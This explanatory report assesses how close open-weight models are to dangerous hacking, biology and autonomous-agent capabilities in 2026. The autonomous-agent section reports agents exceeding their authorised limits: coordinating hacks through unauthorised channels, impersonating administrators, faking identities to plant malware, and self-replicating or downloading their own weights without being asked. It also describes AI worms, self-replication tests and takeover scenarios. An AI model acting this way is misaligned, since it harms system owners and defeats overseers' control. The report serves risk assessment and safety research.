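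GLM-5.3 did less well on tests of whole attacks. AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026) reports that the security firm Irregular found it completed 3 of 13 multi-stage attack scenarios at least once. That was the best result Irregular had recorded for an open model, but it was behind those of the leading closed models. AISI had likewise found GLM-5.2 closer to the frontier on short tasks than on long attacks. It's fair to say that GLM-5.3 matched Mythos Preview at building browser exploits, but nobody has shown that it matched Mythos Preview in every ability that made Anthropic cautious.

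The open-weight model's near-parity with Mythos Preview is consistent with Barry's mid-October estimate of a six-to-seven-month lag in hacking ability, because Mythos Preview was then just over six months old. The open-weight model was announced a little over four months after Mythos Preview.

Frontier models had also improved in the meantime. By August, Mythos 5 scored 78.0% on ExploitBench and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 76.5%, both more than 20 points above GLM-5.3. On ExploitGym, a larger set of 869 exploit-building tasks, GLM-5.3 solved 130 within the longer time limit, and the best closed model in Z.ai's comparison solved 293. In October, Anthropic said that an unreleased model had built five complete attacks on major platforms in its laboratory, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic's Unreleased AI Model Chains Flaws* (2026).

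In Z.ai's comparison of eight models, GLM-5.3 still ranked first on one test, CyberGym, which measures how well models find known vulnerabilities. It scored 84.5%, against 83.8% for Mythos 5, but all eight models scored between 77% and 85%, so the test barely separates them. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* treats the launch as progress in a narrow set of abilities.

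### The October disclosures

About seven weeks after the release, a series of serious vulnerabilities and break-ins became known as "Black October". The most alarming involved PHP, a programming language used by a large share of the world's websites. *The Hackening* (Mowshowitz, 2026) explains that a flaw in PHP let an attacker take control of a computer hosting a website. The flaw was 14 years old, and someone had noticed it in 2024, but nobody had thought it was important.

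Several groups using GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model, recognised the danger of a flaw in PHP. PHP's maintainers planned to keep the details secret until they published the fix on 21 October, but the news got out more than six hours early. Amazon reported that attackers had been using the flaw since 17 October. Some site owners took their sites offline rather than wait for the fix, and the message board 4chan stopped accepting posts.

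The Internet Archive, which preserves old web pages, came under attack and also went offline. Its staff used Claude to write fixes for their older versions of PHP, then used models on their own machines to test the fixes with simulated attacks. The site was running again within about a day. Locally run models therefore helped the defenders, as GLM-5.2 had at Hugging Face.

Other incidents soon followed. Researchers disclosed critical vulnerabilities in GitLab, a platform where programmers store and share code. At the end of the month, the cryptocurrency exchange Binance paused withdrawals amid suspicions that hackers had stolen billions of dollars. In *‘The assertion that the AI is an autonomous being is insane’*, a Fortune report, Lake (2026) describes a month in which AI gave attackers an edge.

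Nothing in these accounts connects the PHP attacks or the suspected Binance theft to the open-weight model GLM-5.3. A closed model is credited with discovering the PHP flaw. XBOW's browser attack and Anthropic's laboratory exploits also came from closed models, and they were research rather than crime. Amazon's report, as Mowshowitz relays it, dates the attacks on websites through PHP but doesn't identify a model. The attackers may have used an open model, a closed one or none.

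Criminals use AI agents. The Hacker News' *Exposed Infrastructure Reveals How Ransomware Affiliates Used AI Agents to Execute Intrusions* (2026) describes extortionists who approved the steps of AI-run attacks on an estimated 62 organisations. Arghire's *AI Framework Autonomously Weaponized Flaws in Real Attacks, Google Says* (2026) reports that Google has observed criminals and government-backed hackers using teams of agents to speed up real attacks. Neither report shows how many of the victims would have escaped if every capable model had been closed.

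The public record also probably understates the role of open models. Researchers who report a flaw responsibly often name the model that helped them, and developers of closed models can search their logs for misuse. A criminal who runs GLM-5.3 on private machines sends no requests to Z.ai and has no reason to tell anyone. A lack of attributed attacks is therefore weak evidence that none took place.

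The discoveries made with closed models support the view that dangerous capabilities appear first in frontier models. They also make it harder to blame October's events on the release of GLM-5.3, because GPT-5.6 Sol was already on sale and could find such flaws. The PHP emergency would probably have happened without GLM-5.3.

### Lambert's case against alarm

Nathan Lambert, who writes the AI newsletter Interconnects, has argued since April that people exaggerate the danger of open models at this level. In *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, he recalled that similar fears about GPT-2 in 2019 and GPT-4 in 2023 had not come true. He thought it was a good balance for open models to catch up after 6 to 18 months. He also expected that most people could not afford to run such a model. He roughly guessed that it would have 8 trillion weights and need about 100 of Nvidia's H100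 chips, at $10,000 a day.

Those two reasons are now much weaker. GLM-5.3 came out less than five months after the announcement of Mythos Preview, and it has 753 billion weights, under a tenth of Lambert's guess. At one byte per weight, it would fit on about ten H100s, which would cost around $1,000 a day at the same prices. That is still too much for casual users, but an extortion gang could easily afford it.

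But Lambert had been open about his uncertainty, and his conclusion did not depend entirely on those guesses. On 6 October he went further, writing that GLM-5.3 had crossed the threshold set by Mythos Preview and that, more than a month after the release, there was little public evidence that much had changed. He also argued that the world would have been "more or less fine" if the weights of Mythos Preview itself had leaked in April. He expected that a leak would have led to more attacks, but that it would have accelerated existing risks rather than caused a sudden jump.

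The PHP emergency came two weeks later. In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, published on 30 October, Lambert (2026) largely stands by his argument but admits he is nervous about it. He concedes that he should have defined "fine", and that it may be the wrong word for an expensive, forced change in how the whole industry maintains software. He gives more credit than before to people in AI safety who had predicted a period of instability. He also notes that an exploit is only one step in an attack. The Firefox attack that Ament and colleagues built, for instance, works only if victims visit a website the attacker controls.

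The warnings Lambert disputes varied in strength. In April the podcaster Rob Wiblin said it would be "an actual disaster" if Mythos Preview fell into the hands of criminals or hostile states. Anthropic wrote that if such capabilities spread to people who would not use them safely, the consequences "could be severe". Lambert considers both exaggerated. He finds Mowshowitz's prediction of "chaos" more reasonable, and says the chaos has so far affected only people who run large digital products.

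Greg Brockman, president of the competitor OpenAI, came even closer to Lambert's view when he said after the launch of GLM-5.3 that open models with such skills would probably "significantly accelerate the threat landscape". He and Lambert both expected acceleration and differed mainly over how alarming it is. Chmura also made a moderate forecast in April, predicting that attackers would make more use of known but unfixed vulnerabilities in common software. The PHP flaw fits this description well.

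The weakest part of Lambert's case is his inference from what happened in September to what would have happened in April. By the time GLM-5.3 came out, Glasswing's members had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in important software, and defenders had been preparing for months. A leak in April would have given attackers the same ability against software that nobody had checked with such a model. If GLM-5.3 did little damage, that may be because withholding Mythos Preview worked. Mowshowitz compares the PHP emergency to the "Y2K" date bug in older computers, which could have caused serious trouble if people had not worked so hard to fix it beforehand.

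### What a few months without catastrophe can show

A quiet period tells us something about how often to expect a catastrophe, and simple arithmetic gives a sense of how much. Suppose that GLM-5.3's release made catastrophic attacks happen at random at a constant average rate of λ per year. The chance of seeing none in *t* years is then

P(none) = e^(−λt)

The table's assumed release date for the weights is 28 August, which is 39 days before Lambert made his claim and 99 days before 5 December.

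| Average rate of catastrophes | Chance of none by 6 October | Chance of none by 5 December |
|---|---|---|
| One a month | 28% | 4% |
| One every three months | 65% | 34% |
| One a year | 90% | 76% |
| One every ten years | 99% | 97% |

By December, the absence of a catastrophe was good evidence against a rate of one a month, but almost no evidence against one a year, which would still be intolerable. Someone who initially thought that one a year and none at all were equally likely should still have put the chance of one a year at about 43%. When Lambert wrote on 6 October, the absence of a catastrophe did not yet rule out even a monthly rate.

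The constant rate is a simplification that could be wrong in either direction. Attackers need time to fine-tune a model, build software around it and choose targets, and victims may not discover a break-in for months, so the first hundred days may be the least informative. But the danger may be greatest just after a release, before defenders have fixed the flaws that the new model can find. In that case, few or no known attacks early on would be more reassuring than the table suggests.

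The nuclear comparison is of limited help, because no event has demonstrated the danger of hacking at the level of Mythos Preview as Hiroshima did for nuclear weapons. The belief that this level is catastrophic rests on laboratory tests and on judgements about how fragile the world's software is, so each month without a catastrophe should count as stronger evidence against the danger than it would with nuclear weapons.

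Whether GLM-5.3 has crossed an absolute threshold also depends on the harm in question. The events of October suggest that current AI is enough to cause emergencies across much of the web, which defenders can contain with great effort. GLM-5.3 could be well past the threshold for causing such emergencies but short of the threshold for causing lasting failures of power or water supplies. When Anthropic withheld a model as dangerous, it was judging the danger to software as it stood in April 2026. The same ability becomes less dangerous as people fix the flaws it can exploit, so the threshold for hacking is less fixed than "absolute" implies.

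The case shows how briefly a developer can keep such a capability scarce. Anthropic predicted that others would match Mythos Preview, and an open model matched it at building exploits within five months, without a new base model. Better evidence about the danger would come from investigators who can tell which attackers are new. If GLM-5.3 gives novices abilities they never had, exploits should start to come from people with no record of building them. A rise in exploits only from established gangs and government hackers would instead fit Lambert's prediction of acceleration.

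## How close are open-weight models to dangerous help with biology?

The best open-weight models of 2026 probably score higher on biology tests than the closed models that first led AI companies to add special safeguards against biological weapons in 2025. It is much less clear whether they could help a beginner complete the laboratory work. The largest public trial found little practical benefit from the leading closed models of mid-2025, and there seems to be no comparable trial of an open-weight model.

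### What counts as dangerous help

Developers usually define a biological threshold by how much a model would help a novice produce a known agent. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenAI staff, gives the company's definition, under which a model has "High" capability in biology if it provides "meaningful counterfactual uplift to novice actors" that lets them create known biological threats. Counterfactual uplift is how much better a person does with the model than the same person would do without it. Researchers can't test this directly, because they would have to ask beginners to make a weapon, so they use written questions and harmless laboratory tasks that need similar skills.

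Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and OpenAI first treated a model as having High capability in biology that July, when it released ChatGPT Agent. Both companies acted as a precaution, without proof that a novice could succeed with either model's help.

Safeguards on leading AI systems include software that monitors conversations and blocks dangerous answers. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes attacks on two such systems released six months apart. An expert needed ten minutes to find a way to make the earlier system answer biological misuse requests, and more than seven hours for the later one. AISI still got past the safeguards of every system it tested. People who download a model can run it without these safeguards, so the model's ability in biology matters most.

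### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

In August 2025 OpenAI published the weights of two models called gpt-oss. Before the release, Wallace and colleagues tried to make the larger one as dangerous as an attacker could. They assumed the attacker had technical expertise and a computing budget of millions of dollars but could not build such a model from scratch. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which cut its refusals to nearly zero without making it less capable. They then trained it on specialist biology material and on searching the web.

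The modified model beat o3, a closed OpenAI model below the High threshold, by one point on one of four internal tests and scored lower on the other three. On four tests from SecureBio, a biotechnology-risk nonprofit, its average score matched o3's and was three to five points higher than DeepSeek R1's. It answered written questions well but was worse than human experts at finding mistakes in laboratory instructions. According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's safety advisers concluded that even this version did not reach High.

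Matching o3's test scores was already a high standard. METR (2026) reports that o3 outperformed 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. The Virology Capabilities Test, one of the SecureBio tests, contains such questions, often with images, that were meant to be impossible to answer by searching the internet. Epoch AI quotes an average score of 22.1% for expert virologists with internet access.

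OpenAI also asked whether gpt-oss would add much to what people could already download. On most of the biology tests, another open-weight model scored about as well. That is a reasonable argument for one release but a poor general rule. If every developer compares its model only with the best one already available, each can score a few points higher than the last, and those gains add up.

### What is known about Chinese models

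Shanghai AI Lab (2025) reported in July that it could not rule out that most of the models it tested were in its "yellow zone" for biological and chemical risk, the middle of three levels, which calls for stronger precautions. It added that any firmer claim would need a more detailed study of how an attack might happen.

More recently, the nonprofit SaferAI found Z.ai's GLM-5.2 only a few months behind GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 on hacking and biology tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. GLM-5.2 refused none of the biology tasks. Both closed models came out in the first half of 2026, so GLM-5.2 is probably ahead of ChatGPT Agent, though this comparison is indirect. OpenAI's classification of ChatGPT Agent was also precautionary, so GLM-5.2 could have passed the level that triggered safeguards in 2025 and still be of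 little use to a novice.

In CAISI's tests, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive biology questions much more often and in more detail than American models running with their public safeguards, though less often than other Chinese models. CAISI cautions that it measured compliance and detail, not accuracy, so a long answer full of mistakes would still count as compliance. CAISI also left GLM-5.2's trained refusals in place, so the result is a lower bound on how often the model would answer if they were removed.

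Public evidence on the strongest open models is thin. Z.ai published no safety framework for GLM-5.2, and there seem to be no detailed public biology results for GLM-5.3 or Kimi K3.1 Pro, which are more capable. Closed models sometimes get much closer inspection. SecureBio spent almost three weeks testing OpenAI's latest model before its release, including a version without biological safeguards. Its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found the model highly capable in biology but not a distinct step up from earlier models. This could mean that frontier progress in biology has slowed, in which case open models may be catching up, or that the tests no longer separate the best models well.

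### Novices on paper and in the laboratory

Someone who answers troubleshooting questions well may still fail at laboratory work, and so may a beginner who has that person's advice. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether AI models help beginners with such work. Its 153 participants were mostly undergraduates and had little laboratory experience. All of them could use the internet, and a randomly chosen half could also use leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without the usual safety filters. They had eight weeks in a fully equipped laboratory to attempt five tasks that together resemble making a virus from its genetic sequence. They were trained only in safety and, before the random assignment, in how to use AI models.

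Four of the 77 people with AI completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without it. With so few successes, the trial could easily have missed a moderate effect. Its 95% confidence interval ranges from AI cutting the success rate to a quarter to AI multiplying it by 2.6. Other results suggested a small benefit. The AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of the 22 intermediate steps that the researchers tracked. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, though the plausible range included no benefit.

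The five people who succeeded without AI show that a few beginners can do this work with a search engine, given eight weeks and a laboratory, though an attacker would have to find the laboratory.

AI made a much bigger difference in a trial of computer-based work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that AI multiplied novices' odds of a correct answer by 4.16 across eight sets of tasks. The exception was a long virology task for which everyone received the key scientific paper. The researchers suspect that AI had less to add because participants already had the paper.

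| Trial | Task | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hong and colleagues | Three core laboratory tasks | 6.6% succeeded | 5.2% succeeded |
| Hong and colleagues | Growing cells | 55.3% succeeded | 68.8% succeeded |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Eight sets of computer tasks | About 5% correct | Over 17% correct |
| *LLM Novice Uplift* | Long virology task, with the key paper | Score of 0.58 | Score of 0.53 |

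AISI also found that non-experts using frontier models had 4.7 times the odds of writing a workable laboratory plan compared with people who had only the internet. The review *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) reports the same pattern in the wider research, where models helped more with digital analysis than with physical work.

Test scores could overstate practical help for several reasons. A test supplies a clear question and all the relevant facts, while a beginner may not know what has gone wrong or what to ask, and can't easily tell a bad answer from a good one. Some of the work also depends on manual skill that comes with practice. In the laboratory trial, both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, and the AI group's opinion of the models fell over the weeks.

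### Would newer models help more?

Poor advice explains part of the weak result, and it is the obstacle that better models are most likely to remove. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) re-examined one of the tasks, which began with choosing materials and a method at a computer. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having requested the right materials, but many of them had requested wrong materials too, and their notebooks showed that only 29 people ended up using a combination of materials and a method that could have worked. Only 12 people finished the task, and the count of 56 had made a lack of hands-on skill seem to be the cause.

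On those figures, the success rate at the hands-on stage was 41%, almost twice the 21% that the original count implies. Even 41% may be too high for a typical beginner, because the people who chose well may also have been better at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes that misled participants, and that they handle badly written questions better. If open models are only months behind, some may already have improved in the same way.

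Small improvements at each stage of a project can also add up to a large improvement overall. Suppose a project has five stages and a beginner has a 60% chance of getting through each. The chance of finishing is about 8%. If AI raises the chance at each stage to 70%, the chance of finishing more than doubles, to about 17%.

Researchers disagree about how much a lack of experience would protect the public. Jia, Bostock and Mak (*The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, 2026) argue that people often treat very different skills as one obstacle. They estimate that routine manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without, while diagnosing an unfamiliar failure takes years of experience. They think the simplest routes to misuse need only the routine skills. The laboratory trial partly supports them, since more than half of the group without AI learned to grow cells. But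 about 94% of all participants failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks, so learning the individual skills was evidently not enough.

AISI says novices in its internal studies have succeeded at hard laboratory tasks using AI, and that those who used it more did better. It hasn't published success rates for a comparison group, so the size of the benefit is unknown. Hong and colleagues found no link between heavier AI use and better results in growing cells.

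A large effect in a future trial would be alarming but would not make an attack certain. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters associated a fivefold uplift with twice the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. The most useful trial would repeat the 2025 trial with a current open-weight model whose refusals have been removed. It should include people with some biological training, who need less help than novices and whom public laboratory trials have so far neglected.

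### Does filtering the training data keep a model safe?

A developer who plans to publish a model can remove dangerous material from its training data so that the model never learns it. AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) notes that developers have sometimes used this filtering to justify releasing weights.

Lightly filtering training data seems to achieve little. OpenAI filtered hazardous biological material from the data for gpt-oss and roughly halved its use of several biology-related datasets. Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut back in this way. The two performed about equally well on biology.

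Stricter filtering works better, but retraining the model can undo it. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) studied models that learn from protein sequences instead of ordinary text. Removing viral proteins from the training data made the models worse at predictions about viruses, especially those that infect people, and left other abilities largely intact. The effect was stronger in larger models. But fine-tuning on the missing sequences restored the lost performance, and even for the largest model this cost only about $80 in computing. At the rental price Lambert assumed for hacking models, $80 buys less than a day on one chip.

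The $80 figure is for a protein model and is not an estimate of the cost of restoring a filtered language model. Language models are much larger, and practical laboratory knowledge may be harder to collect than protein sequences. AISI says that undoing strict filtering often takes far more computing than undoing safeguards added after training. But only one person has to undo the filtering, because others can then copy the restored model as easily as the original.

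Filtering also can't stop users from giving a model the information it lacks. They can paste in a scientific paper or connect the model to the web. Web access substantially improved scores on biological risk tests in OpenAI's earlier work. Filtering may make a model less useful to a novice who doesn't know what to look for, but it may barely hinder someone who can find the right papers.

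## Does a catastrophic autonomous agent need a frontier model?

Whether an autonomous agent would need a frontier model to cause a catastrophe depends on the kind of catastrophe. Open-weight models small enough to run on one chip have already broken into test machines and installed working copies of themselves. A single destructive attack takes more skill, but how much depends on the target. An AI that tried to take control would have to outdo governments and rival AIs, so it would probably need to be at or near the frontier.

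The table separates abilities with a roughly fixed standard from those whose difficulty depends on opponents.

| Threat | Roughly fixed abilities | Abilities that depend on defenders and rival AIs |
|---|---|---|
| Copies that sustain themselves | Install and run a model on a new machine; work for weeks without help | Break into machines; pass identity checks; earn more than the computers cost; spread faster than defenders remove copies |
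| Mass harm through one attack | Carry out a long plan; understand the target well enough to damage it | Get past current security; finish before anyone intervenes |
| Taking control against organised opposition | All of the fixed abilities above | Out-plan governments; hide from better AIs; gather computers, money and allies faster than opponents can take them away |

Only the abilities in the middle column have absolute thresholds. Those in the right-hand column can lose their value as defences improve.

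### Copies that keep themselves running

In the first scenario, an agent buys or steals access to computers, runs copies of itself on them, and uses the copies to get access to more. Switching off one machine would not stop it. According to *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (Air, Volkov and colleagues, 2026), METR described this threat in 2024 as "rogue replication", in which agents acquire resources and evade shutdown.

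AISI's RepliBench (2025) divided self-replication into parts, such as obtaining the model's weights, obtaining computers, installing a copy, and keeping it running. On 15 of its 20 groups of tasks, Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a better than even chance of succeeding at least once in ten tries. AISI later reported that on 11 of the 20 groups, the best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, while two models in the summer of 2025 succeeded more than 60% of the time. Models were better at the early steps, obtaining money and computers, than at installing copies and keeping them running.

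RepliBench scored each part of self-replication separately, but a real agent would have to do all of them in a row without being noticed. If there were four independent stages, each with a 60% chance of success, the agent would have about a 13% chance of completing all four. AISI thought the models of 2025 were unlikely to succeed in real conditions.

In May 2026 Air and colleagues tested several of the steps together. An agent had to find a flaw in a website, use it to take over the server, copy a model and its software there, and get the copy to answer questions. The open-weight models, from Alibaba's Qwen family, copied themselves. The closed models could not reach their own weights, so they copied a Qwen model instead. The study's success rates exclude runs in which a model refused the task.

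| Model | Access | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | Closed | 0% |
| Claude Opus 4 (May 2025) | Closed | 6% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, on two chips | Open-weight | 19% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, on one chip | Open-weight | 33% |
| GPT-5.4 (March 2026) | Closed | 33% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | Closed | 81% |

In a further test, Qwen3.6-27B spread from a machine in Canada to machines in the United States, Finland and India, exploiting a different flaw each time. This took 2 hours 41 minutes, and no human intervened after the first instruction. The small open model was well behind the best closed model but ahead of the leading models of a year earlier.

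The targets were easy. Each had one simple flaw, no active defences, and a server password stored where the agent could find it. The agent also did not have to work out which machine to attack. Air and colleagues think finding vulnerable servers with suitable chips would probably be the hardest step in the real world.

In *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms*, Guan, Blanchard and colleagues (2026) reduced that obstacle by letting infected machines share a model. A worm is malicious software that copies itself from machine to machine. Traditional worms carry a fixed set of attacks, so people can stop them by patching a known list of flaws. Their worm used an open-weight model running on a single chip to work out an attack for each target. When it infected a machine with a suitable chip, it installed a copy of the model there. Weaker machines, down to internet-connected household devices,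 sent requests to those copies.

The researchers released the worm 15 times on an isolated network of 33 machines seeded with common security flaws. In a week it spread to about 20 of them on average, through as many as seven generations of copies. It also read published warnings about three flaws that became public after the model's training ended, and exploited them. The researchers deliberately gave the worm no way to hide, so a criminal's version might be harder to detect, but a real network might be better defended.

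Spreading through a laboratory network is still easier than surviving on the internet. Suppose, for illustration, that each copy creates *b* new copies a day and defenders remove copies at a rate of *d* a day. After *t* days the number of copies is

N(t) = N(0) × e^((b − d)t)

If a copy reproduces every five days on average and survives for ten, then *b* is 0.2, *d* is 0.1, and the number of copies doubles about every week. If defenders remove copies after four days instead, *d* is 0.25 and the copies die out. Air and colleagues cite ten days as the median time that organisations take to detect an intrusion, and one replication in their tests took 30 to 60 minutes. A model needs a fixed level of capability to replicate at all, but whether its copies multiply depends on how quickly people find them and how many vulnerable machines remain.

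An older model selling honest work would also have to compete with newer models that do it better, so it might not earn enough to pay for the computing power it rents. Fraud and theft don't have this problem, because stolen money is worth the same whichever model takes it.

An open-weight model also has an advantage here because it can download its own weights, while a closed frontier model would first have to steal its weights from a guarded company. In some of the tests by Air and colleagues, the agent found the Qwen weights on Hugging Face and downloaded them, although nobody had suggested it.

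AI companies have given replication less weight in their safety policies. Anthropic's policy once listed it as a trigger for stricter safeguards, but the 2026 version does not. OpenAI moved it to a research category, where it no longer delays a release.

### Mass harm through one attack

In the second scenario, the agent has to succeed only once and doesn't have to survive. A person can supply the motive. *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models*, a 2025 Alignment Forum post, describes how an anonymous developer told an early agent called ChaosGPT to "destroy humanity" in April 2023. ChaosGPT did no serious damage. A biological attack would still need somebody to do the laboratory work, so hacking comes closest to an attack that an agent could carry out alone.

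The hardest public test of this is Zero Energy, a simulated company network. According to AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), the network has stronger security than "The Last Ones" and no deliberately planted way in. GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs it completed, and an unrelated infrastructure fault stopped the twelfth, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026). GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, never succeeded.

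Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and used about $50 of computing. It also cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching the network, and a mistake in the setup gave the model a head start.

One model always failed to break into the network, while its successors always succeeded. This only weakly supports the frontier-only view, because the network's difficulty is fixed and an open-weight model as capable as GPT-6 Astra should be able to break in too. If open models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, one will reach that level in 2027.

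The difference between the models may also be smaller than it looks. Twelve failures in 12 attempts would be consistent with a success rate of up to about 22%, so an attacker who kept trying might eventually get in. But more attempts would not help if the model always got stuck at the same obstacle.

Other tests showed a more gradual improvement. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* compared the same two generations at finding unknown flaws in real software and hardware. The success rate on hard challenges rose from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 39% for GPT-6 Astra, and on medium ones from 15% to 30%. Neither model solved any challenges in the most difficult group, "Elite".

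None of these tests measured mass harm. Shutting down a region's power for weeks would take more than getting into a company's network. The attacker would also need knowledge of the equipment and a way to stop engineers from restoring power. But an attacker can choose a badly defended target, and Kimi K3, an open-weight model, had already completed the easier "The Last Ones" in one of ten attempts. The level of capability needed for a catastrophe may therefore depend more on the worst-protected networks whose failure would kill people than on the best-protected ones.

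### Taking control against organised opposition

The third scenario is different because the agent's opponents would keep responding. Governments could seize data centres, companies could use better AI to search for the agent, and banks could freeze its accounts. The agent would have to keep its position against all of them, so its ability relative to theirs would matter more than its absolute ability.

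So far, even frontier agents seem to fall well short of being able to cause a catastrophe autonomously. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* assessed whether agents working inside AI companies could start a "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. METR concluded that they plausibly had the means, motive and opportunity to start small ones, but not the means to make them highly robust. Secure AI Now's summary of the report, *Frontier AI models are already misbehaving*, explains that the agents lacked the judgement and reliability to withstand a serious investigation.

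Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reached a similar view of Anthropic's models as of July. Their best guess was that the risk of catastrophe was low, mainly because the models were not capable enough. They call the review relatively lightweight and based it only on Anthropic's internal report.

Those assessments are reassuring about today's trailing models, which are weaker than the agents METR assessed. But open models will probably reach those agents' level. If an agent at that level fails because it is incompetent, better models will remove that obstacle, whereas an obstacle created by opponents having something better will last as long as they keep their lead and use it.

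An agent that trails the frontier might also improve itself. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan et al., 2025) describes a threshold at which agents could rapidly reach catastrophic capabilities, for example within a year. Catastrophic capabilities are those sufficient to disrupt key government institutions or kill tens of millions of people. The agents would need little compute by the standards of frontier developers at the time, and no more help than a handful of people with ordinary technical skills could give. An agent that escaped or leaked after this point could be fairly harmless at first and become extremely dangerous months or years later.

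If an agent can rapidly improve itself, keeping today's frontier models out of reach would not be enough, because an agent behind the frontier could later become capable of causing a catastrophe without anyone publishing a better model. Clymer and colleagues are highly uncertain that such rapid improvement will happen. Frontier developers could also use similar methods with far more computers, so an escaped agent might improve quickly and still fall further behind.

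### What the incidents of 2026 show

In 2026, several AI agents took actions on real systems that nobody had asked for. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes OpenAI agents that coordinated a hack of Hugging Face over several days through an unauthorised shared message board. *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (Moody, 2026) describes another case, in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks. Some agents posed as the wiki's administrator by using an account name with a Cyrillic letter in place of an identical-looking Latin one.

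A third case began on 25 July, during one of AISI's hacking tests. According to OpenAI, the agents had instructions to break into three connected simulated environments and to attack only specified networks. Agents went beyond those limits in 19 instances. GPT-5.6 Sol was responsible for two, and the rest involved another company's model, which RANE's *Cyber AI agents demonstrate unsanctioned deceptive activity* (2026) identifies as Anthropic's Mythos 5. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one agent faked human identities to plant malicious software. On the day this became public, OpenAI also disclosed that another of its agents had broken into a real website.

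In a much less sophisticated incident in July, Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models, sent a false tip to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders, Fortune reported in October. The tip ended up as spam.

These cases show that an agent with very little ability can act in ways its operator did not intend. Haiku 4.5 only had to fill in a form to do so. The damage depends on the agent's skill and what it can access, and the most serious break-ins involved much stronger models.

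Older models may behave this way too. Companies and government testers run their newest models most intensively, often with safeguards off, and they keep records. Recorded incidents would therefore cluster at the frontier even if older models were just as prone to them.

The incidents are also weak evidence about whether an AI would try to survive or seize power. In AISI's test, the agents had orders to hack something and went too far. Moody objects that "rogue" is an unhelpful word for software. Sourbut's *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (2026) keeps the word but distinguishes breaking into systems and breaking out of a test, which have happened, from a full escape, which has not.

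Evidence is mixed on whether models would replicate without instructions. AISI saw no spontaneous attempts in its tests up to 2025. But in an experiment that Air and colleagues describe, more than half of the models tried to copy themselves when they controlled a group of servers and came under pressure to keep a service running. The answer matters less for the first two threats, because a person can tell an open-weight agent to spread or attack.

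### Is loss of control mainly a problem inside laboratories?

Many researchers who work on keeping AI under control worry much less about open models than about the ones inside leading companies. The writer of *We Have No Plan for Preventing Loss of Control in Open Models* heard this repeatedly while visiting a research centre in August 2024. The argument has four premises:

1. The best closed models stay far enough ahead that any danger of losing control appears in a laboratory first.
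2. The laboratory recognises the danger and tells the public.
3. The world then has time to act before open models catch up.
4. Developers stop publishing models at that level, by choice or because governments force them to.

If all four hold, no model capable of causing a loss of control ever becomes available outside the laboratories.

The events of 2026 fit the first premise, since the most serious known incidents involved closed models. But people may later be able to add a dangerous ability to an open model already in circulation. A commenter on the post cited Meta's largest Llama 3 model, published in July 2024. By February 2025, anyone could cheaply train it to reason at length before answering, using 1,000 worked examples. This had not been possible when the model came out.

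The post disputes the second premise because companies had become more secretive and researchers had no agreed standard for what would count as a serious warning. Even Anthropic, whose commitments were probably the strongest, promised to publish safety summaries only for models it had deployed. Disclosure since then has been uneven. AISI published its account of the July test within two weeks of its start, but Moody reports that OpenAI seems to have known about the wiki incident for many months before disclosing it.

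The third premise has weakened. According to the post, one estimate put open models about a year behind, and even a year was too short for governments to negotiate and enforce worldwide rules. Most estimates in 2026 are between three and seven months.

The fourth premise looks weakest. It fails if even one developer keeps publishing, and in 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg argued that open models should be safer against unintended harm because more people can examine them. That same year, the industry fiercely opposed a modest Californian bill that would have covered open models. More recently, Z.ai released GLM-5.3 despite its unexpected skill at hacking. Nobody had reported losing control of that model, so this was not a direct test, but it suggests that an alarming result in one company may not stop another from publishing.

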